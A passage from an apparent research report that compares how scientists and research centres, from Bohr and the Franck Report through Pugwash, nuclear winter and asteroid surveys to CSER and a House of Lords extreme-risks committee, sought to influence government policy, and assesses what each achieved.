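A clearer proposal might have prevented the confusion, but it probably would not have persuaded Churchill, who was against telling the Russians anything and still was at Potsdam the following summer. Bohr was also unlucky. The Russian physicist Peter Kapitza had invited him to Moscow, and Frankfurter had no clearance to know about the bomb. Bohr had cleared his friendly refusal to Kapitza with the British secret service, and Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) records that he and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet. Even so, suspicion of him cut off his access to Roosevelt, and he never managed to see Stimson. He went public in 1950 with his *Open Letter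 to the United Nations*, then returned to private approaches without much success.

### Byrnes and the Franck Report

By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard, now at the project's laboratory in Chicago, wondered what the bomb was for. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt warning of an arms race with Russia. He suggested delaying the bomb's use, setting up international controls, and creating a cabinet-level committee that would listen to scientists. Einstein again supplied an introduction, although secrecy prevented Szilard from telling him what the memorandum said. Eleanor Roosevelt agreed to see Szilard on 8 May, but the president died on 12 April.

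Szilard knew many people who could have reached Roosevelt but nobody who could reach Truman. A colleague with contacts in Kansas City, Truman's political base, helped him get to the White House, where the president's appointments secretary sent him to James Byrnes. Byrnes had been a senator and a Supreme Court justice, and Truman would soon make him secretary of state. On 28 May Szilard and two colleagues visited him at home in South Carolina. According to Szilard, Byrnes said that Congress would want to see results for the $2 billion it had spent, and that the bomb would make Russia easier to deal with in eastern Europe. Byrnes wrote in his memoirs that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policymaking had made a bad impression on him.

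Byrnes also represented Truman on the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up that month to study the control of atomic energy (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Interim Committee*, 2014). On 1 June, four days after Szilard's visit, Byrnes recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, and the committee agreed (meeting log, quoted in Wikiwand, *Interim Committee*). He said on television in 1965 that he had always had in mind the importance of ending the Pacific war before the Russians came in (NZPA-Reuter, *War-time Ally Mistrusted*). Szilard had warned him about how Russia would react to the bomb, but Byrnes saw it partly as a way to manage Russia, so a better-written memorandum would hardly have persuaded him.

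The Chicago scientists tried again after this decision. Arthur Compton, who led the laboratory, briefed his staff about the Interim Committee on 2 June. The chemist and physicist James Franck then chaired a group of seven, including Szilard, that finished its paper on 11 June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly by secrecy, cornering uranium, or building more bombs than anyone else. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make other countries distrust any American offer to outlaw the weapon. It proposed that the government first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

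Much of the paper reads like a reply to Byrnes. Franck and colleagues said that Americans would accept keeping an expensive weapon for an emergency, as they had with poison gas. They thought it very unlikely that a country as large as Russia had no big uranium deposits. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But the paper wrongly gives the area of the United States as about six million square miles, when the true figure was under four million.

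The Franck Report made a more definite request than Bohr's memorandum, but an official had to settle two difficult questions before knowing what the scientists wanted him to do. If the government thought international control unlikely, the report advised against even a demonstration of the bomb, because delay would lengthen the American lead. But it added that delay might be unwise if the public would not pay for more research without a demonstration.

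Franck took the paper to Washington but did not see Stimson. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he presented it to an assistant, and Compton attached a note criticising it for ignoring the lives that using the bomb might save. Stimson may never have read the paper. The Interim Committee's four scientific advisers, Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi, did consider a demonstration. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they wrote on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Officials who wanted to reject the Chicago paper could therefore cite scientists at least as eminent as those who had written it.

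According to Bush's record, Roosevelt himself had asked nine months earlier, on 22 September 1944, whether to use the bomb against Japan or only to test it at full scale in the United States and threaten Japan with it. Bush replied that the decision could wait for quite a time, and Roosevelt agreed. Franck's proposal would have had a better chance then, while the question was still open, but Franck could not have known that Roosevelt had raised it.

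The scientific advisers also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and the Interim Committee agreed on 21 June. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and Stalin wished him luck with it. Oppenheimer thought this was "carrying casualness rather far". Officials had adopted a version of Bohr's request but left out the discussion of future control, which was its purpose. Petitions from scientists against unrestricted use of the bomb never reached Truman, according to the newspaper report *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*.

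### The campaign for civilian control

After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, scientists could finally speak to journalists, legislators and the public. On 3 October, Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill to govern atomic energy, which gave the scientists something specific to oppose. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had drafted it during the summer. *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) shows that both attended the committee's meeting on 19 July. Their bill gave control to a part-time commission and an administrator who could be a serving military officer, and it set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy.

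May tried to end the hearings after one day, but scientists protested and he allowed a second, when Szilard testified against the bill. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had endorsed it, partly because they wanted a quick settlement so that research could continue. Many younger scientists disagreed. Around the beginning of November, groups from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small office in Washington and relied heavily on volunteers. The fullest history of the campaign is *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) by Alice Kimball Smith, who knew many of the scientists from living at Los Alamos, where her husband worked.

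The scientists got their opening when the Senate created a special committee on atomic energy instead of sending the May–Johnson bill to its military committee. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, led the new committee. Almost none of its members understood the subject they had to write a law about, so they took on the physicist Edward Condon as scientific adviser, and other scientists explained the basics to them. The committee's counsel, James Newman, came from a White House office where officials already disliked the bill because it gave the president too little control over the commission.

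On 20 December McMahon introduced a rival bill to create a full-time civilian commission. The federation's members could now make a specific request of legislators, to support one bill and oppose the other. They testified, briefed reporters and worked with churches, trade unions and women's organisations. Truman had at first supported May–Johnson, but he endorsed civilian control in a letter to McMahon on 1 February 1946. Later that month news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the case for military control. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with wide powers to review the commission's work, and after a public outcry the committee agreed on a weaker version. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

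Of the four approaches, the McMahon Act is the clearest case of policymakers adopting what the scientists proposed, although the scientists shared the credit with Truman's officials and with senators who did not want the military committees to control the subject. The scientists also had to accept much that they disliked, including severe secrecy and a ban on sharing atomic information even with Britain. McMahon and his colleagues did not know that Roosevelt had promised Churchill at Hyde Park that the United States would share this information.

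The scientists did not achieve their larger aim of international control. Oppenheimer helped write a detailed American plan, and Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. Physicists from the two sides had no regular meetings on the subject until the Pugwash conferences began in 1957.

### Rank, precision and timing

| Approach | Main contact | Ask | Timing | Result |
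|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | President | A trusted go-between and help with uranium and funds | Six weeks after war began in Europe | A committee and $6,000, then delay |
| Bohr, 1944 | President and prime minister | Early talks with the Soviet Union, leading to an open world | Before the bomb existed, in the middle of the war | Rejection and suspicion |
| Szilard and Franck, 1945 | Byrnes and an assistant to Stimson | Delay, then a demonstration | Just before and just after the Interim Committee's decision | No change in the use of the bomb |
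| Federation, 1945–46 | A first-term senator and his committee | Defeat one bill and pass another | After Hiroshima, while Congress was writing the law | Civilian control |

A contact's rank is a poor guide to the result. Bohr reached both Roosevelt and Churchill and ended up worse off than before, while the federation's most useful ally was McMahon, a junior senator. McMahon had authority over the law the scientists cared about, and he needed their help to write it. Roosevelt had authority over Bohr's proposal too, but he could ignore it without making his own work harder.

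Precision seems to have helped when officials were undecided or already agreed with the aim, and to have made little difference otherwise. The two approaches that led to official action both made fairly precise requests. But two other precise proposals failed because people with the power to refuse them wanted something else. The proposal to demonstrate the bomb on a barren island was specific enough for someone to organise, and the American plan for international control was much more detailed than anything Bohr wrote.

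Timing explains the results better, but it is hard to separate from secrecy. The federation campaigned while Congress was still deciding, and it could recruit allies in public. Franck could do neither, so it is impossible to tell whether timing or secrecy mattered more. Stopping a bill in Congress is also easier than changing a president's war plans, even with the same contacts and equally good arguments.

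Four cases are too few to establish how much each of these factors mattered, especially since Szilard took part in three of them and many of the same officials were involved in more than one. They can show that some advantages are not sufficient. Bohr had great prestige, powerful friends and a meeting with each leader, and he still failed, so a small group without his prestige or friends should not expect a high-level meeting to be enough. The federation's success is harder to generalise from, because few groups that study existential risk have been in a similar position. Its members had built the bomb, the government needed people like them to run its laboratories, and newspapers had just told the whole country what their work could do.

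## What did later scientific groups bring to governments, and what came of it?

Later scientific groups rarely offered governments anything as valuable as the federation's knowledge of the bomb. Four of them brought different things: a theory about missile defence, a call to scrap almost all nuclear weapons, a plan for finding asteroids, and a simulated smallpox attack.

### Pugwash and the test ban

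In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test went wrong and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, sickening the crew and killing one of them. The following year Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto by the philosopher Bertrand Russell that urged scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes the first meeting, in July 1957, when twenty-two scientists from ten countries gathered at the estate of Cyrus Eaton, a steel magnate, in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They wanted to influence governments, keep scientists in touch with each other and educate the public.

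The Pugwash Conferences, as the meetings became known, ran on very little money. The organisers broke with Eaton because Americans came to see him as pro-Soviet, and then struggled to replace him. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) reports that the American group thought it needed $50,000 for 1963, roughly $500,000 in today's money, but in most years made do with about half that.

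Many of the scientists already had the access that small groups usually lack. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, weeks before he became Kennedy's science adviser. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista recalls in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that American delegates at times kept in close contact with the White House, partly to show their foreign colleagues that they were worth talking to. But in the early 1960s the State Department forbade some of the government's arms-control advisers to hold separate talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name.

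One of the group's most precise ideas concerned a ban on nuclear tests. Other countries can detect a test in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union thought they would be spies. Arms Control Association (2025) records that talks on a complete ban failed because the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections.

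At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed boxes of seismic instruments in each country, so that fewer inspectors would need to visit. The idea reached the negotiations, and in December 1962 Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year, but the Americans insisted on at least seven inspections. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, so nobody needed the boxes.

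British Pugwash (2025) claims that the 1962 meeting influenced the treaty. The meeting may have helped to keep the two sides talking, but the treaty did not use its main proposal. Other people were also carrying ideas between the two governments. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough* (Pietrobon, 2016) examines one of them, a magazine editor who met both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout had also given both leaders their own reasons to want an agreement.

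### Pugwash and missile defence

There is a stronger case that Pugwash influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. An anti-ballistic missile destroys an incoming nuclear missile before it lands. American scientists came to think that defending a whole country this way would be dangerous. The other side could overwhelm the defences by building more warheads, which was usually cheaper than building defences, so both arsenals would grow. In a crisis, each side would also have a motive to strike first, because its defences would then face only the missiles that had survived its attack.

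According to Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, Soviet scientists learned this argument at Pugwash and related meetings and helped persuade their leaders. The treaty limited each country to two defended sites, later cut to one. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* checks each step of Evangelista's case and finds that the evidence is weaker for the steps closer to the leaders.

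American scientists very probably changed some Soviet minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of their argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after thought that informal meetings in between had changed his view. Scientists from the two countries also met in a smaller study group from 1961 to 1975, so the Americans had several chances to make their case.

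The Soviet scientists had good connections to Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, but Rani found very little evidence that they raised the subject with them directly. They may have done so anyway, since few records of such advice have been found. Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials. At a summit in June 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to Kosygin, who angrily replied that defence was moral. If the scientists had briefed Kosygin by then, they had not convinced him.

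Even if they convinced him later, he and Brezhnev might have signed anyway. Both badly wanted an arms agreement with the United States, and their technical advisers may have told them that missile defence would not work, in which case they were giving up very little. Evangelista thinks some Soviet leaders still had hopes for the technology and needed the scientists' argument to give it up. Rani considers the two accounts about equally likely. That makes the odds that Pugwash was crucial roughly even at best, yet Rani calls the case a big win for unofficial diplomacy. One reader of the essay pointed out this tension, and another worried that studying Pugwash because it succeeded would teach people little about the typical dialogue. Rani replied that the aim was to find out how much such meetings can achieve at their best. That is reasonable, but a funder would also want to know how often they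 achieve nothing.

On the American side, homeowners deserve some of the credit. Pugwash (2025) recounts how the US Army decided to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities, and how Congress started listening to the scientists who had been criticising the system only after residents objected. In August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping it, and Nixon later traded it away for limits on the Soviet system. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) attributes the treaty's success partly to its appeal to people with different goals, whether disarmament, a stable balance, or an advantage over the Soviet Union.

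Participants have sometimes claimed much more. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, wrote a report to persuade the Soviet Academy of Sciences to keep supporting it. Slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, list six agreements that he credited to Pugwash proposals, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

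Political scientists call the kind of group that spread the argument about missile defence an epistemic community. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) popularised the term for a network of recognised experts who share some values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a practical aim. Such experts can influence governments when officials face a technical problem and don't know what their own interests require. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) applies the term to the American theorists of arms control, whose ideas spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the ABM Treaty. It finds that they were several factions with some common ground. Bowerman attributed his team's failure to disagreement among experts on existential risk. The arms controllers did not agree on everything either, but they agreed on a few points that negotiators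 could use.

### Nuclear winter

On 23 December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* that became known by their initials, TTAPS. They calculated that smoke from burning cities, together with dust, could block most sunlight for weeks. After a nuclear war of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, a small fraction of the American and Soviet arsenals, might bring months of frost if the bombs fell on large cities. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no horizontal winds or seasons. They acknowledged that the oceans would make the cooling milder, especially near coasts.

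Sagan, already famous for his television series *Cosmos*, publicised the findings after the paper had passed peer review but before other scientists could read it in a journal. Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt* describes his article in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine with more than ten million readers, as stressing the worst case and leaving out most of the caveats. Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* reports that he then announced the findings at a conference in Washington on Halloween, telling the audience that he wished it were "only a ghost story".

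In *Foreign Affairs* he also called for rapid cuts to fewer than 1,000 nuclear weapons worldwide, so that no war could be large enough to cause nuclear winter, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985). WNYC's *How the Threat of Nuclear Winter Changed the Cold War* quotes a television interview in which he compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash in gasoline, one with 9,000 matches and the other with 7,000. If each match stands for one weapon, they would have had to give up more than 15 of every 16. Only the two governments acting together could do that, and his final target did not specify what either should do first.

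Sagan testified at several hearings in Congress in 1984 and 1985, and legislators required the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to report on nuclear winter. In a short report in March 1985, Weinberger accepted that it was possible but saw no need to change policy. He thought it strengthened the case for deterrence and for Reagan's plan to build missile defences. The government also paid for more research. As in Bowerman's meetings nearly thirty years later, officials could accept that a danger was real without accepting the scientists' proposals for dealing with it.

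The new research weakened Sagan's position. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had used a three-dimensional model with oceans and seasons, argued that the cooling would be more like autumn than winter. In 1990 Sagan and his four co-authors published their own reassessment, which put average summer cooling over land in the northern mid-latitudes at 10 to 20°C. Cooling on that scale could still destroy harvests and starve huge numbers of people, but the estimate was milder than the original figures, and critics treated it as a retreat. Sagan weakened his position further in January 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt the climate over much of Asia and the smoke did not rise high enough to do so.

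Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) attributes the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, and also to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics. It is hard to tell how much the scientific dispute hurt the group's standing with officials, since Weinberger had rejected Sagan's policy before the milder results appeared. But Sagan made himself more vulnerable than necessary by tying a number of warheads to a threshold in an early model, so that any change in the model threatened the policy too. If he had asked only for research, corrections to the model would have been among the results he was asking for.

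The idea of nuclear winter may have mattered more in Moscow. Gorbachev said in 2000 that American and Russian models of it had been a great stimulus to act, though politicians' memories of their own motives are not very reliable. Since 2007, Toon, Alan Robock and others have found with modern climate models that the cooling from a full-scale war could last for years, longer than the 1983 paper suggested.

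### Looking for asteroids

Interest in asteroid impacts grew after 1980, when Luis Alvarez and his colleagues argued that one had killed the dinosaurs. NASA's *Introduction* to its later survey report mentions a 1981 workshop in Colorado on the danger, which led to no programme. In 1989 an asteroid passed the Earth within twice the distance of the Moon. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional body for engineers, recommended studies of how to find such objects faster and how to stop one from hitting the Earth. It took its recommendations to the House committee that oversaw NASA, and Congress told NASA to hold a workshop.

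The astronomer David Morrison led the group behind NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, which reported in January 1992. It proposed an international network that would raise asteroid discoveries from a few a month to as many as a thousand. At the existing rate, finding nearly all the large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit would have taken several centuries, and the network would cut this to about 25 years. According to *An international program to protect the earth from impact catastrophe*, the network needed six telescopes with apertures of two to three metres to find nearly all the objects at least a kilometre across, roughly the size at which an impact could threaten civilisation. The telescopes would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

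The proposal was as clear as an official could want, but nobody paid for it. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, his testimony to Congress, Morrison (2002) said that ten years earlier the work had very little support outside the committee he was addressing. He liked to say that fewer people were searching for asteroids than worked in a single McDonald's.

In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some about as wide as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. That summer the House committee asked NASA how it could catalogue the large near-Earth objects within ten years. Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, chaired the group that answered in NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report*, which suggested a five-year budget. In May 1998 NASA promised Congress that it would find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects more than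 a kilometre across within ten years.

NASA did this without building the six telescopes. Electronic detectors had improved, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory found a large share of the asteroids with Air Force telescopes about a metre across. In 2011 astronomers working with a NASA infrared telescope estimated that there were 981 of these asteroids and that surveys had found 911 of them, or 93 per cent. NASA had probably been a little short of the goal at the end of 2008 and met it perhaps two or three years late. The lower estimate of the total also helped, since 911 would have been less than half of the 2,000 or so asteroids estimated in the 1992 report.

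The next goal went worse. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. There are many thousands of these, and they are much fainter than larger ones. SpaceNews reports that the United States was spending $4 million a year on the search when a National Research Council committee judged the goal impossible because Congress had not supplied new funds. NASA had found well under half of the objects by the deadline. Astronomers still had good access during this period, but congressional hearings did not produce the money. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* (2008) records one such hearing, held in November 2007, on the progress of the search.

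### The Dark Winter exercise

D. A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a centre for civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins University in 1998. He had noticed that the big federal meetings on biological attacks included police, firefighters and arms-control specialists but no doctors. The centre was small, with 20 staff when it moved to Pittsburgh in 2003. *Smallpox* (O'Toole, 1999), a journal article by his colleague, described a scenario in which terrorists released the virus while the vice president was visiting an imaginary city, but an article in a journal was unlikely to reach the vice president.

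In June 2001 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and three partners, including the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran an exercise called *Dark Winter*. Over two days at Andrews Air Force Base, prominent people played members of the National Security Council during a smallpox outbreak. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself, and former CIA director James Woolsey played the director of the CIA. The organisers gave them briefings, memos and fake television reports. Keating asked for enough vaccine for all 3.5 million people in his state within 72 hours, but the country had only 12 million doses for 280 million people.

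*In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (CIDRAP News, 2002) reports that after 13 simulated days there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine was running out. When the players asked what would happen next, O'Toole estimated three million infections and a million deaths. The scenario was pessimistic because the organisers assumed that each early patient would infect about ten others. Later that year, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reviewed historical outbreaks and thought that the usual number was much lower.

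The choice of players was a large part of the plan. According to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, the organisers wanted to shock influential people in Washington, and O'Toole thought the exercise had "succeeded magnificently". Nunn could get a hearing far more easily than an epidemiologist, and on 23 July he testified to a House committee that the country was unprepared. After 11 September Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing, which O'Toole and others gave him that month. Pitt Med reports that the government ordered new vaccine within a week. By the time the article appeared, the United States had 300 million doses.

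That account overstates the exercise's effect. The CDC had already ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before Dark Winter. The biggest order, for 155 million doses at $428 million, came on 28 November 2001, after anthrax letters sent to journalists and senators had killed five people. The 300 million also included tens of millions of old doses that a manufacturer donated in 2002. Nunn's testimony led to no comparable order between the exercise in June and the attacks in September.

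However, the attacks do not explain why the government bought so much smallpox vaccine. The hijackers used aeroplanes, and the letters contained anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. Somebody had to persuade officials that smallpox might be next, and the exercise had just shown a group of influential people what a smallpox attack might look like. Henderson and others had also been warning about smallpox for years, so the exercise does not deserve all the credit.

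### Did a named agency, a cost and a measurable goal help?

Only the 1992 asteroid plan had all three from the start. Even so, NASA adopted its goal only six years later and did not pay for the network. The number was probably more useful afterwards, because legislators could ask NASA at each hearing what percentage it had found. The 2005 target also named NASA and set a percentage and a deadline, but these were not enough without funding.

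Dark Winter pointed to an obvious plan, which was to buy enough vaccine for every American, though its organisers did not present a costed version. The health department already bought vaccine, manufacturers could quote a price, and anyone could compare the number of doses with the population. Once the attacks had opened a policy window, officials acted within months. Sagan's proposal contained a number but no agency, cost or first step, and neither government adopted it. Pugwash does not fit the pattern, because its members brought an argument about missile defence, and government negotiators turned it into a limit on the number of sites.

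These details seem to have helped officials act quickly once they had decided to, but it is harder to show that the details persuaded anyone to act. The asteroid search and the vaccine were also cheap by the standards of defence spending, and they had few opponents. Counting asteroids takes no money from any industry, and drug companies gain from a vaccine order. Sagan, by contrast, was asking two armed forces to give up most of their most powerful weapons. A costed timetable would have answered some obvious questions about how to make those cuts, but Weinberger opposed the cuts themselves.

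## How do research centres come to be invited as witnesses and advisers?

American astronomers could take their asteroid plans to a House committee that already oversaw NASA, but no committee of the British Parliament has permanent responsibility for human survival. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) therefore helped to set up a group of legislators interested in it. A few years later, a House of Lords committee on extreme risks invited some of these researchers to give evidence.

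### The group for future generations

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in November 2012. In 2018 Natalie Jones, a Cambridge doctoral student and research affiliate of the centre, co-wrote a paper in the journal *Futures* about how to represent people not yet born. Future people cannot vote or complain, and the paper recommended an all-party parliamentary group to speak for them. According to Cambridge's case study for the national research assessment, CSER researchers then created the group with MPs and peers from several parties. The centre also hosted the group's secretariat, which handles its administration, for the group's first year.

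The group held five events in Parliament on managing technological risks. Four CSER researchers spoke at them, and one also wrote the report on the series. In late 2019 the group and CSER jointly launched an inquiry into long-term thinking in policymaking. Setting up and staffing such a group is a useful way for a centre to get a hearing, but an invitation from that group is weak evidence that legislators sought the centre's advice.

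Lord Bird, founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*, became co-chair of the all-party group in February 2019. On 1 March he visited CSER to discuss a campaign and a bill to protect future generations. CSER researchers advised on the drafting, and the draft included some of the 2018 paper's recommendations. It also followed the example of a 2015 Welsh law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Bird introduced it in the Lords as a private member's bill, but it never became law. The all-party group's future is also uncertain, because such groups have to register again after each general election.

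The case study's two strong causal claims both rest on testimonials. The group's coordinator wrote that the group would not exist without CSER's research, and Bird said that without the centre his campaign would not have started and there would be no draft bill. Both were well placed to know what had happened, but they were also allies of the centre and could only guess what would have happened without it. The claim about the group is easier to believe, because the paper came first and the centre then supplied the secretariat, whereas Bird could have copied the Welsh law without the centre's help. A bill before Parliament counts as modest uptake, since any peer can introduce one.

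Some of the centre's other claims have weaker support. The case study says that CSER significantly influenced the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, but the evidence it cites is a copy of the centre's own advice to the Commission, which does not show that the advice changed anything. It cites web pages about two invitation-only policy conferences in 2018, which is reasonable because it claims only that researchers attended.

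The most prestigious invitation in the case study went to the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER. He helped organise a workshop at the Vatican in May 2014 and afterwards urged Pope Francis to speak about climate change. The Pope did so at length in an encyclical the next year. Dasgupta already belonged to one of the Vatican's academies, so he probably owed this access more to his own career than to the centre.

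### How the Lords committee chose its witnesses

Each year the House of Lords sets up a few temporary committees on subjects that its members propose. Rees, a peer, seems to have prompted the one on risk assessment and risk planning. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister described the committee's report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by him. The Lords appointed the committee in October 2020, when Covid-19 had made it easy to argue that Britain was badly prepared. The Oxford team that wanted a similar inquiry before 2014 had no such crisis to point to and no peer to lead it.

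Lord Arbuthnot, a former chair of the Commons Defence Committee, led the committee of twelve. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) lists the members' outside interests. Three members declared a connection with CSER, a small research centre. Rees declared his research there, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Triesman declared that they were visiting researchers.

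Between November 2020 and June 2021 the committee heard 85 witnesses, four of whom worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Piers Millett from Oxford appeared at the second session and Simon Beard from CSER at the fourth. Cassidy Nelson from Oxford and Catherine Rhodes from Cambridge later answered questions about biosecurity. The witness list describes Rhodes as a member of a biosecurity project at St Catharine's College, but CSER points out that she was also CSER's executive director.

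Only four of the committee's 85 witnesses were researchers from the two centres. Most witnesses were officials, emergency planners, military officers, business people or academics in other fields, and three were novelists. But four is a good number for two small centres, especially as two of the researchers appeared early, when a committee is still deciding what its inquiry is about.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, is not on the list of witnesses or among those who sent written evidence, although it had ties to the people involved. Nelson sat on its board, and its chief executive, Angus Mercer, and its director, Sophie Dannreuther, were both CSER affiliates. But CLTR was new, and a committee looking for experts could more easily find a university researcher and defend the choice. A committee invited CLTR later, when taking evidence on the government's Resilience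 Framework. By then the think tank had published a substantial report on the subject.

The two university centres had four advantages: committee members who knew them, published research, the names of Oxford and Cambridge, and a subject that was already in the news. One inquiry cannot show which mattered most. A personal connection was clearly not necessary for every witness, since Opi Outhwaite, a law lecturer at St Mary's University who worked at neither centre, testified about biosecurity alongside Nelson and Rhodes. But the inquiry itself may have depended on such a connection, because it might not have happened if Rees had not wanted a committee on extreme risks.

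### The proposals in front of the committee

*Three lines of defence*, Toby Ord's written evidence to the committee in January 2021, was much more precise than what Bowerman's team, which had included Ord, had offered officials. Ord borrowed a structure that banks and other large companies use, in which the people who run each part of a business manage its risks, a separate team supervises them, and independent auditors check both. In his version, eight new units inside government departments would manage particular risks, such as engineered pathogens or a failure of the electricity grid. A new deputy national security adviser with a small office would supervise them, and an institute outside government would audit the whole arrangement.

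Ord priced all this at £8.26 million a year, down to the salaries of the administrative assistants. He added that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that about twenty experts were interested in the jobs. Officials had once told his colleagues that the government could not afford more research on catastrophic risks. The possible donations addressed that objection, but a minister might not want private donors to help pay for a body that audits the government.

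Ord's costing has two weaknesses. It gives 2.32 per cent as the employer's pension contribution, but that is the rate at which civil servants build up their pensions. Departments were paying about 27 per cent of salary, so the posts inside government would have cost roughly half a million pounds a year more than Ord estimated. The total also omits the most expensive ideas, which Ord left for the new units to cost. One was free computing power for researchers working on AI safety and on socially useful applications of AI. Five months later, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) put its cost at £35 million a year, more than four times that of the original package. Even so, Ord had given the Treasury specific figures to debate, and the sums were tiny compared with the cost of the pandemic.

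*Future Proof*, CLTR's report, kept the three lines of defence but replaced the deputy national security adviser with a government chief risk officer, and it added more proposals on biosecurity and AI. Rees and Browne endorsed it while sitting on the committee, and two witnesses, Lord Harris and Sir Oliver Letwin, also endorsed it. Committee members are allowed to have opinions, and Rees and Browne had declared their links to CSER. But if the committee then agreed with *Future Proof*, it would be agreeing with a report that two of its members had already endorsed.

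CSER's own submission was much less specific. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues gave no costs and rarely said which department should act. They recommended that the government study how dangers interact instead of treating each one separately. They divided a catastrophe into three parts: a system that people depend on breaks down, the damage spreads around the world, and nobody prevents or limits it. In a pandemic, for example, the virus damages the body, travellers spread it, and governments fail to contain it in time. Avin and colleagues also wanted more regular horizon scanning, attention to global inequality, and international limits on the military use of AI.

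### What the committee recommended and the government accepted

The committee reported in December 2021, and the UK Government published its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* in March 2022. The table shows their answers alongside the main proposals from Ord, CSER and CLTR.

| Subject | Proposal | Committee | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in charge | Ord: a deputy national security adviser; CLTR: a chief risk officer | A chief risk officer | Agreed with the principle, would consider the post later |
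| Independent scrutiny | Ord and CLTR: a separate institute | An Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by the chief risk officer | Agreed with the principle, would consider the office later |
| Work within departments | Ord and CLTR: new risk units | Joint working groups and regular audits, but no new units | No request for units to answer |
| National Security Risk Assessment | Ord and CLTR: cover unlikely and emerging risks better; CLTR: assess vulnerability | Look five years ahead, and 15 for some risks; assess vulnerability | Considered this as part of its own review |
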